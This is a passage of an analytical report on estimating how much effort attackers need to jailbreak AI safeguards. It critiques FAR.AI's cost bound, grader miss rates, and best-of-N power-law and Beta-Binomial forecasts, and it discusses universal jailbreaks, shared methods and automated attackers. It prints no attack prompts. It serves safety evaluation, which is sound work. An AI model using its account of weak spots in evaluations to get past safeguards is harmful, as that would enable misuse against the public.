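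The announcement also overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as effective in every domain. Timm and colleagues counted attacks that were universal in at least one domain, and they found no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do, so the factor D raises the cost when candidates share techniques. It compares the techniques in each pair of candidates. If one candidate uses techniques A, B and C and another uses A, B and D, they share two of four techniques, an overlap of 0.5. Two equally successful candidates with that overlap count as 1.33 distinct ones, which multiplies the cost by 2/1.33, or 1.5.

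The correction seems right for a developer, who might block all ten variants with one repair. It is harder to justify as a measure of effort for the attacker in their model, who draws candidates at random and stops at the first that works. The attacker is equally likely to find one of ten working candidates whether or not they are similar. Similarity makes the estimate less certain, because ten variants are weaker evidence about the wider space of attacks, but it doesn't lengthen the average search. The correction still raises the estimated effort, which makes the safeguards look stronger.

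### What the $14,200 figure bounds

When no candidate succeeded, W was zero and the formula gave no finite answer. Timm and colleagues replaced W with 3, the limit from the rule of three, and obtained $14,200. If a universal jailbreak exists, they conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that sum to find it. The announcement states a little more cautiously that an attacker would "likely need to spend more than $14,000" to find one in this way.

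Both statements treat a lower bound on the average cost as the minimum any attacker must spend. If the average cost of random search were exactly $14,200, one attacker in twenty would succeed by spending about $730 or less, and half by spending $9,800 or less. Only about 37% would spend more than the average. If the formula and the grading are sound, the data show only that the average cost of a random search through this set of combinations is probably at least $14,200.

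An attacker also doesn't have to search at random. The expert's candidates were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the expert's 500 candidates was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either, but 500 failures exclude only success rates above about 1 in 167, while 1,000 failures exclude those above about 1 in 333. At the same price per candidate, the lower bound on cost would therefore be half as high for expert-guided search, about $7,100. Even this bound assumes that one red-teamer's choices are a random sample of what experts would try.

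Timm and colleagues say the adaptive attacks they left out are particularly effective against the most robust systems. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Davies reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute have broken every system they tested, taking about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Those figures are for other models, so they don't contradict the FAR.AI result, but they are a reason not to treat it as evidence that no jailbreak exists.

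The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a cybersecurity jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model in June 2026. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and the newsletter describes the problem as addressed but doesn't specify whether the method was universal. FAR.AI tested the restored model in the week of 13 July, so its result of zero applies to safeguards that had recently failed and that Anthropic had presumably strengthened.

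The figure is also puzzling because it is the same for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. That price depends on what the company charges and how long the model's answers are, so four models are very unlikely to produce the same figure by chance. The figure is also the same for attackers who screen and those who don't. If very few candidates pass the screen, an attacker who screens makes only slightly more than 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, so her bound should be close to $1,100.

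Timm and colleagues don't explain the match, but it would occur if they calculated a single ceiling for all models from one price and the full 103 attempts per candidate. With 1,000 candidates, that price would be about 41 cents an attempt. If they did use a single ceiling, the $14,200 is a rough placeholder for "none found" rather than an estimate for any particular model, and the true bound for a careful attacker could be lower by a factor of ten or more.

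### Jailbreaks that the graders miss

A count of zero successful attacks is only as reliable as the graders' ability to recognise a success. Timm and colleagues compared automated verdicts on 600 answers with labels assigned by hand by five members of FAR.AI's red team. The automated graders missed 58 of the 246 real successes (23.6%) and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes.

Graders judge single answers, so their errors lower every candidate's score. Because they miss 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold on average. This is a more serious problem than if graders overlooked a quarter of all universal jailbreaks, which would change the rule of three only modestly, from 3/T to 4/T.

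In biology, the graders missed 33.3% of real successes. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. If the grading errors were independent, it would reach the threshold less than one time in ten. None of the four models in the table has a recorded successful jailbreak in biology, and grading errors may be part of the reason.

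The graders may miss fewer successes than the 33.3% figure suggests. That figure comes from only 60 answers, with a 95% range from 23% to 46%. The same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so the graders must miss fewer successes for at least some strong attacks, perhaps because those attacks produce clearer answers.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed successes and argue that they don't affect the comparison between models, since error rates were similar. But they could measure the miss rate only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the final labels, none of the 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real success, so the miss rate for well-defended models is unknown. The final labels may also make the graders look slightly more accurate than they are. Reviewers rechecked only the answers where human and machine had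 disagreed, which could lower the measured error but not raise it. Before that review, the miss rate was 28.5%.

### Whether the next find will be new

After a round with some successes, a developer usually fixes the weaknesses the red team reported. The remaining risk then depends on attack methods nobody has found yet. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate a similar quantity while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. Their estimator uses the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample. The more of these there are, the more the sample has probably missed, and little is likely to be missing if every item appears repeatedly.

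*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives an estimate that suits red-teaming, where only some items are of interest. The chance that the next draw is an interesting item not seen before is about U/n, where n is the number of draws so far and U is the number of interesting items seen exactly once. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 random candidate attacks and 40 work. The team sorts the 40 into 12 methods, five of which occur only once. The chance that the next candidate reveals a new working method is then about 5 in 1,000, and the chance that the next working candidate uses a new method is about 5 in 40.

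If the three successful testers in the made-up round used three different methods, each method occurred once, and the estimated rate of new methods is 3 per 353 hours. That equals the overall success rate, so blocking those three methods gives the developer no reason to expect fewer successes next time. If all three testers used the same method, blocking it could help a great deal. No other method would have succeeded in the 353 hours, so the rule of three would support a mean effort of at least 118 hours once that method is blocked.

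These estimates are rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimator to study factual errors, states a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N),

where N is the number of draws. For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points, far too wide to confirm a chance of 0.5%. The guarantee covers the worst case and the usual error may be much smaller, but a developer who needs assurance about rare events would need many more draws. The estimator is also no help after a round with no successes. It then gives zero, however short the round was, and the developer has to fall back on the rule of three.

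The result also depends on what counts as the same method. If each combination of techniques counts as a separate method, all of Grok's 63 random jailbreaks occurred once, and the next is almost certain to be new. Grouping them by core strategy could give a very different answer. Timm and colleagues found that the expert's candidates succeeded most in the same models and domains as the random ones, and concluded that expertise improved attacks on known weak points but did not uncover different ones. That would be a reason to use broad groups.

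The guarantee assumes that the draws are independent and come from one unchanging source. This reasonably fits a program that combines techniques at random, but human testers learn, copy one another and avoid methods they know a colleague has already reported. If a team pays only for new methods, its testers will tend to avoid the old ones, and their next find will be more likely to be new than the estimate suggests.

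## Extrapolating to more attempts than were tested

When a program makes the attempts, a developer can count them exactly and run thousands more. She can then check a forecast by fitting a curve to the first 1,000 attempts, predicting the result of 10,000, and running the other 9,000, which is hard to do with human testers. Several groups have done this since 2024. Their forecasts have often been close, but some made safeguards look stronger than they were.

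### Equal and unequal requests

Suppose an attack on a particular request has the same chance p of working on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all N attempts fail is then (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

Researchers usually report an average over many requests called the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. If requests differ in difficulty, this average rises more slowly with more attempts than the formula for a single request would suggest.

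For example, suppose half the requests have a 1.9% chance per attempt and the other half have 0.1%. The average is still 1%, but the ASR is only 47% after 100 attempts and 82% after 1,000. By the hundredth attempt, the attack has succeeded on most of the easier requests. Those that remain are mostly the harder ones, so the next attempt is less likely to bring a new success, even though each request's chance per attempt hasn't changed.

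For a given average chance of success per attempt, the ASR over more than one attempt is always lower when requests differ in their chances than when they don't. The same effect appeared among the ten testers in the made-up round, where 400 hours could bring success to 97% of them if they were equally able and to 30% if they were not.

### A power law for the average

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an automated attack that submits random variations of a request until one works or it reaches a limit on attempts. They tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for text inputs and up to 7,200 for images and sound. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

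For many of the models, the results followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

The constants a and b differ between models. The formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, which a developer can extend beyond the number of attempts tested. When the ASR is close to 1, −ln(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded. A power law through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a b of about 0.28, so −ln(ASR) roughly halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. At 100,000 attempts, this power law predicts an ASR of 88%.

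Hughes and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the final result. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for sound). The forecasts were accurate for some models with low final success rates, but consistently too low for models with high ones. Underestimating an attacker's success is more dangerous than overestimating it, but these errors may matter little in practice, because a developer would probably treat a system as broken whether the forecast was 80% or 90%.

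Grading caused another error in the same direction. The program stopped trying a request once its automated grader recorded a success. Human reviewers later overturned some of these verdicts, and those requests then counted as failures even though the program had attempts left. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this made the curve level off as if the attack had reached its limit, when it had not been shown to. A developer who extended the flat part would have understated the risk.

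These models are now several generations old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. The formula has stayed relevant longer, partly because other researchers wanted to know why it worked.

### Why the average follows a power law

For a single request, −ln(ASR) is approximately (1 − p)^N when N is large, so it falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in the data from Hughes and colleagues, and in data on language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. Each request or problem followed its own exponential curve, while the average across them usually followed a power law.

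Their explanation is that a few very hard requests come to dominate the average. After N attempts, nearly all requests with a per-attempt chance of success well above 1/N have succeeded at least once, and nearly all those with a chance well below 1/N have not. The share of requests that have never succeeded is therefore roughly the share whose chance is below 1/N. If the share with a chance below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the share that have never succeeded is proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law.

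Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The exponent therefore depends on how many requests are almost, but not completely, safe. A small b means that there are many such requests and that an attacker's progress is slow.

Tests provide the least information about requests that rarely succeed. If a request has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt, there is a 90% probability that 100 attempts will all fail. With a chance of one in a million, they will almost certainly all fail too, so the results usually won't distinguish between the two requests.

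Schaeffer and colleagues choose a distribution of success rates that matches the share of requests below the limit of what the test can measure, then use it to calculate the success rate for any number of attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent b, their estimate had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual line-fitting method. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing for the same accuracy. The true exponent is unknown for the real jailbreak data, so they could only compare the two methods with each other. The estimates agreed reasonably well, though less closely than for mathematics.

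### The Beta-Binomial estimate

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α corresponds to the exponent b.

One convenience of the Beta distribution is that the average over requests has an exact formula. The probability that a randomly chosen request survives N attempts is

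β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier attempts failed. With α = 0.5 and β = 50, the first factor is 50/50.5, so the first attempt succeeds about 1% of the time. After 100 failed attempts on a request, the next factor is 150/150.5, and the chance of success is 0.33%. After 1,000 failures, it is 0.05%.

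The table compares this distribution with a set of requests that all have the same chance per attempt, equal to the Beta distribution's mean.

| Attempts per request | ASR if all chances are equal | ASR if chances follow Beta(0.5, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 93% |

A developer who stopped at ten attempts could not tell these cases apart. If she assumed equal chances when the truth was Beta(0.5, 50), she would overstate the risk at 1,000 attempts by about 22 points. This errs on the side of caution, though it might lead her to restrict the system needlessly. It would be dangerous to assume Beta(0.5, 50) when the chances were equal, because she would expect an attacker to need almost 20,000 attempts per request to reach 95%, when about 300 would be enough.

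Assuming equal chances is cautious when she extrapolates to more attempts than she tested, but it can underestimate the risk when she extrapolates to fewer. Suppose she measures a 42% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and wants to know what an attacker could do in ten before losing his account. Equal chances would imply 5.4%, but if the chances follow Beta(0.5, 50), the answer is 8.8%.

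To use the method, Feng and colleagues make n attempts on each request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. Their preferred forecast then starts from the measured result at n attempts and uses only α:

1 − ASR(N) = (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

They tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two graders. They predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success frequency as its true chance of success, had an average error of 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so its forecasts tend to be too low.

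The better forecasts also tended to understate the risk. Nine of the 12 were too low, two were too high and one was exact. In the worst case, the forecast was 82.5% and the attack reached 88.6%. The small average error is less impressive than it looks because the true ASR was above 90% in eight of the 12 combinations, which left little room for those forecasts to be too low.

### From success rates to effort

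A small error in the success rate can hide a large error in the effort an attacker needs. The same formula, rearranged, gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate:

N = n × [(1 − ASR(n)) / (1 − target)]^(1/α).

Suppose an attack succeeds on 42% of requests within 100 attempts. If α is 0.6, the formula predicts 86% at 1,000 attempts, and about 5,900 attempts to reach 95%. If α is 0.4, it predicts 77% at 1,000 attempts but about 45,000 to reach 95%. A modest disagreement about success therefore becomes a nearly eightfold disagreement about effort. (Feng and colleagues' discussion has the effect of α backwards. Their formula shows correctly that a smaller α means slower progress and more attempts.)

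They report three forecasts of this kind, made from 200 attempts per request with a target of 95%. One predicted 382 attempts where 320 were enough, overstating the attacker's effort by about a fifth. The other two predicted 466 and 197 attempts, where the attack needed 484 and 223. These are good results, but the attempts needed were always less than two and a half times the 200 tested, so the results are weak evidence about a forecast of 45,000 attempts from a test of 100.

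Using fewer requests seems to increase the error only modestly. When Feng and colleagues used 80 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it was 2.9. But the fitted α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, one model and one grader, so the developer has to fit them again if any of these changes.

The strongest attack in a short test may not be the strongest in a long one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one of the three attacks had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt, but a higher one after 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it led by 93% to 75%. A developer who had used single-attempt results to choose an attack for further testing would have chosen the wrong one.

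### When the curve changes shape

A power law requires some requests to be almost perfectly safe. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show what happens when none are. They consider the probability that a single answer is safe, and how high that probability gets across all requests. If it comes arbitrarily close to 1, the share of requests that survive N attempts follows a power law. If it stops short of 1, even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing each time. The share that survives is then eventually proportional to

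e^(−μN) × N^(−ν),

where e^(−μ) is the highest probability of a safe answer and ν describes how many requests come close to it. If μ is zero, only the power law is left. Otherwise the exponential term takes over once N is around 1/μ.

A small minimum chance of success can be hard to detect in a short test. In the Beta(0.5, 50) example, adding an independent 0.1% chance that any attempt succeeds, whatever the request, raises the ASR at 100 attempts from 42% to 48%. A test with 159 requests could easily miss that difference. At 1,000 attempts the ASR rises from 78% to 92%, and at 10,000 from 93% to nearly 100%. A developer who fitted a power law to the first 100 attempts would therefore understate the risk at 1,000 attempts, by much more than any difference she could have seen in the test.

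Halder and colleagues found signs of both patterns in experiments. Under a strong attack, the results for a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, deviated far from a power law. The highest probability of a safe answer was about 0.9, and at that rate fewer than 1% of requests would get only safe answers in 44 attempts. A stronger commercial model still followed a power law under attack. They also derived both patterns from a simplified model from the physics of magnets, in which a stronger attack moves the system from slow growth to fast growth. They claim only qualitative agreement between this theory and real language models.

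Schaeffer and colleagues had seen a similar departure for Llama 3 8B, where the ASR rose faster than any power law allows. The attack had succeeded on every request within its budget, so no nearly safe requests slowed the rise in the average. These results suggest that a stronger attack can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. A developer who has tested only a weak attack can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to the forecast.

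In *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests against three open models with an added defence. The attack succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests. Because so many requests withstood every attempt, they modified the Beta model to include a group of requests on which the attack could never succeed.

Zhang and colleagues' modified model did not fit even the data they had used to build it. At 100 attempts it predicted success rates of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%, all too low. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, each lower than the rate the attack had already achieved in 100. They therefore drew no conclusion about larger budgets. They attribute the misfit to two clusters in the success probabilities, because the attack worked on some requests in nearly every attempt and on many others only rarely. A single Beta distribution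 can't represent this pattern.

This did not directly test Feng and colleagues' method, because the added group and the fitting procedure were both different. But it shows that their preferred formula could hide a poorly fitting Beta distribution, because the formula starts from the measured ASR and so always matches the data at that point. Zhang and colleagues noticed the poor fit because their version was not anchored to the measured ASR. A developer who uses the anchored formula could check for this problem by fitting it to the first 20 attempts and comparing its forecast for 100 with the measured result.

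The assumption that some requests have no chance of falling is also questionable. It caps every forecast, but the only evidence for it is that some requests survived 100 attempts. As the one-in-1,000 example showed, many of those requests may still fall with more attempts.

### The worst query in a large deployment

A developer can't tell from an average over requests whether any will get through. A deployed system may receive millions of different queries, and for some harms one bad answer is too many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

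A model may refuse a query 999 times and answer it the next time. The chance that a single answer to a query contains the harmful content is called the query's elicitation probability. A small test can measure this probability for each of its queries, even if the model never gives a harmful answer during the test. The task is to predict the largest elicitation probability among many more queries of the same kind.

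Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If the highest scores follow a common pattern known as a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed. In terms of probabilities, the forecast is

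−ln(p_n) = C × n^(−k),

where p_n is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and C and k come from the fitted line. This has the same form as the power law of Hughes and colleagues, but it describes the most dangerous query instead of the average request.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in a thousand. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 has then halved −ln(p_n). If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 exceeds 3%, and one in 100,000 exceeds 18%. A deployment of 100,000 queries would therefore be expected to contain one that works about one time in six, even though the model almost always refused the worst query in the test.

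For their main test, Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A comparison method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

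The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method therefore seems to work well most of the time but sometimes fail badly. Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set because they depend on only ten queries.

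The forecast was too high more often than too low, which is the cautious direction. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the comparison method and the 50% expected of an unbiased method. A developer who relied on a single forecast would still have about a one in three chance of underestimating her worst query.

In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of particular harmful text directly from the model, which let them measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling. An outside red team that sees only the model's answers would instead have to submit each query many times, and would again have trouble telling very small probabilities from zero.

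### How the attempts are arranged

"A hundred attempts" may mean a hundred independent tries, or ten searches of ten steps each, in which each step builds on the last. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. It compares two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using 50 harmful requests and a language model as the grader.

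Under the original settings, an attack called rewriting could run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and it succeeded on 64% of requests. An attack called DeepInception got one response per request and succeeded on 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses per request. Rewriting's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%, so rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind.

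The formula for independent attempts accounts for much of this. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests and every request is equally hard, five independent searches would succeed on about 58%, not far from the measured 64%. If one DeepInception response succeeds 32% of the time, five would succeed on about 85% of equally hard requests. The measured 66% is lower, as expected if some requests are harder than others. The change in the number of tries therefore explains the changed comparison, without either attack having to become stronger or weaker per try.

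This calculation is only a plausibility check. The new settings changed the number of rewriting searches and the number of responses, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't repeat the runs or claim that the differences are statistically significant. But a developer who had tested only the single search might have dismissed the rewriting attack as too weak to worry about, which would be a dangerous mistake if real attackers can restart as often as they like.

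Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each. With one response per request, the ASR was zero under all three grading methods. With 100, it was 100% under a method that only checked for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under the language-model grader. One author, reading the responses informally, estimated it at about 42%.

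Much of that gap probably comes from harmless or incoherent answers that some graders counted as successes. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one false success in 63% of sets of 100 harmless answers. A curve of success against attempts can therefore rise steadily even when the attack achieves nothing. This error overstates the risk and can also mislead a developer comparing two safeguards, because the one that produces more varied harmless answers may look weaker. The informal 42% is still far above zero, so a single refusal is poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

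### A fixed system and a fixed attack

All these forecasts assume that the system stays the same from one attempt to the next. This is reasonable for a script running against an unchanged model. In deployment, the developer may ban the attacker's account after 50 attempts or fix the weakness after 500, and the forecast for 10,000 attempts would then overstate what that attacker achieves. If the developer releases a new version that is easier to attack, the forecast may be too low.

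They also assume that the method of attack stays the same. Jones and colleagues require the test queries and the deployment queries to come from the same source, and note that data from early users would only partly ensure this because usage changes over time. Feng and colleagues assume that attempts on a request are independent and equally likely to succeed. Neither assumption allows for attackers who learn from refusals, or for attacks invented after the test.

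Learning is a particular problem because it may make the chance that the next attempt brings a new success rise instead of fall. This probably happened in Anthropic's public demonstration. Nobody succeeded in the first five days of that exercise, so a forecast made then would have had no successes to fit, and the formulas would not have predicted that the chance was about to increase.

The forecasts have also been tested least on strong safeguards, where developers would most want them. Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues checked their forecasts over a tenfold increase in attempts, mostly on systems whose safeguards failed on a majority of requests. A developer who has seen only one success, as in Anthropic's bounty on its production system, can't estimate how the chance of success varies and has little more to work with than the bound for tests with few or no successes.

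The power law and the Beta-Binomial estimate treat each request as a separate target that takes its own number of attempts to break. This assumption fails once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests. The attempts that matter are then the ones it took to find the jailbreak. A developer could in principle apply the same mathematics to candidate jailbreak methods instead of requests, but would need a test in which several methods had worked.

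The made-up developer, whose ten testers worked 40 hours each, can extrapolate fairly safely in only one case. If the attacker with 400 hours starts a known script the morning after the round and leaves it running, she can forecast his success from the script's first few thousand attempts, but she can't if he spends those hours thinking.

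## What changes between two evaluations

Attacker effort is easiest to estimate when the same script runs against the same model. During the six months between evaluations, the developer in the example can't control who attacks her system or what they know, and she will probably change the system herself. More attackers, shared methods and better tools tend to make safeguards easier to break, while her updates can make them easier or harder to break.

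### More people trying

The ten testers had three successes in 353 hours, so an average tester would need about 118 hours to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people, none more skilled than the testers, each spend one hour on the system. At the same success rate, they would produce about 8.5 successes, and the chance that all of them fail is about one in 5,000. If they all started at once, the first success would come after about seven minutes on average.

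A developer can therefore be right about how much effort one attacker needs and still be badly wrong about how soon somebody will succeed, because that depends on the total hours all attackers spend.

The figure of 8.5 is uncertain because it comes from only three successes. Using the confidence bounds on the mean effort (45 and 430 hours), the expected number could be anywhere from about 2 to 22. A more serious problem is that a newcomer may be much less likely to succeed in their first hour than a tester in their thirtieth. Nobody in the made-up round succeeded before hour 12. Suppose the chance of success per hour grows in proportion to the time already spent, and 30% of people still succeed within 40 hours. The 1,000 visitors would then produce only about 0.2 successes in total. If they each stayed for 40 hours, they would produce roughly 300, whether the chance per hour is constant or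 grows this way.

Casual visitors are a large threat if success depends on luck or a fresh idea, but a much smaller one if it depends on learning the system. Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesise that attackers rarely succeed while they are still learning, which suggests the threat is smaller. Anthropic's public demonstration also suggests this, since all four successes came on the sixth and seventh days.

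A crowd is also more varied than a small team. If one person in 200 could break the safeguards within an hour, a group of ten testers would include such a person 5% of the time, while a crowd of 1,000 would include about five. The developer's evaluation would usually miss people with this ability.

A deployed model can have a very large number of users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. One in 100,000 of 200 million people is 2,000 people. If each spent an hour trying to jailbreak a model, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, more than the estimated 1,736 hours in Anthropic's bounty on its production system.

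### Shared methods

Unless one of the 8.5 people who succeed posts a universal jailbreak, everybody else still needs about 118 hours. After such a post, they need only the time it takes to find it and copy the method. Even if each person who succeeds has only a one in ten chance of posting the method, the chance that at least one does is 57%.

Effort therefore drops suddenly, and no smooth curve describes it. Suppose somebody posts a working method after four months, and using it takes six minutes. The average effort is 118 hours until that day and six minutes afterwards. A developer who measured 118 hours at one round and six minutes at the next, six months later, might draw a straight line between them. The line would give 59 hours after three months, when the true figure was still 118 hours, and about 20 hours after five months, when it was six minutes. The line is most dangerously wrong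 just after publication, when it overstates the effort the most.

A published method also removes most of the differences between attackers. All ten testers could copy a method from a post, including the seven who failed in 40 hours. Some methods need skilled prompting and many retries, but copying one will usually take far less effort than discovering it did.

The developer can reverse the fall by blocking the method. Effort then jumps up again, though perhaps not to its earlier level, because attackers may be able to adapt the old idea. Over a long interval, effort could drop and recover several times, and two evaluations might miss all of these changes.

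Attackers can accumulate knowledge without publishing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company uses the same outside red teams for many launches, and that many of their members build up knowledge and attack techniques over time. The hours recorded for these members in a new round leave out years of practice. Private groups of attackers can presumably build up knowledge in the same way, in which case attacks take less effort for their members but still take a lot for everyone else.

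Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their attacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

### Better tools and attacking models

A tool that doubles a tester's speed halves the hours she needs, even if the safeguards are as strong as before. The tool might be a program that writes and tests candidate attacks, or a better AI model that helps with the work. Some of the cost then moves from labour to computing, so a developer who records only hours could mistake this shift for a collapse in effort.

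In testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Few attackers could match that. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, who has less than $30,000, could afford at most 4% of that time.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from these searches on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in OpenAI's first internal campaign. After OpenAI strengthened the defences, the rate fell to zero. That result applies only to this jailbreak, and an attacker with a new search method could find others.

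OpenAI has also trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and it added a description of GPT-Red to the system card on 3 August. GPT-Red learns by self-play, repeatedly attacking a model and improving from the results. It is strongest at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in messages or material that another model processes. GPT-Red suggests that an attacking program can improve between evaluations with more computing, without a person having to invent a new method. It isn't direct evidence that attackers need less effort, because prompt injection differs from the jailbreaks discussed here and outsiders don't have GPT-Red.

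Automated attacks have also beaten classifiers that had withstood long human testing. A developer whose last round used only human testers should therefore not assume that the testers' hours are a good estimate of the effort an attacker with such tools would need.

### Updates to the model and its safeguards

Developers often change a system between evaluations, and an update meant to help ordinary users may also help attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains one way that helping users can conflict with stopping attackers. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer it calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks, but it also frustrates people with legitimate questions.

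Anthropic made the margin for cybersecurity much larger in Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, but it later reduced the margin for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced changes that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. A fallback occurs when the system hands a request to a less capable model. Attackers would gain nothing if the changes affected only harmless requests, but they might need less effort if the changes also let through some requests close to the dangerous ones. The 85% figure measures the drop in how often users run into the safeguards, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

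Monitoring can change too. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* offers the next version to eligible customers with no retention until new safeguards with customer-controlled storage are ready. A round that tests only whether attacks get past the classifiers would not detect any effect of this change.

A single release can also strengthen some safeguards and weaken others. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. But in tests of the model's own refusals, without the separate monitors, the share of safe responses to the most serious biology prompts fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for Sol, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Unsafe responses therefore rose by about a third. Between the same two versions, the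 share of harmless biology requests that the model wrongly refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%.

Neither the tenfold increase nor the slight regression measures how much longer or shorter an attack on the full system would take. The monitors may catch requests the model no longer refuses, and blocking more activity doesn't necessarily stop a skilled attacker. A developer would need to attack the updated system to find out.

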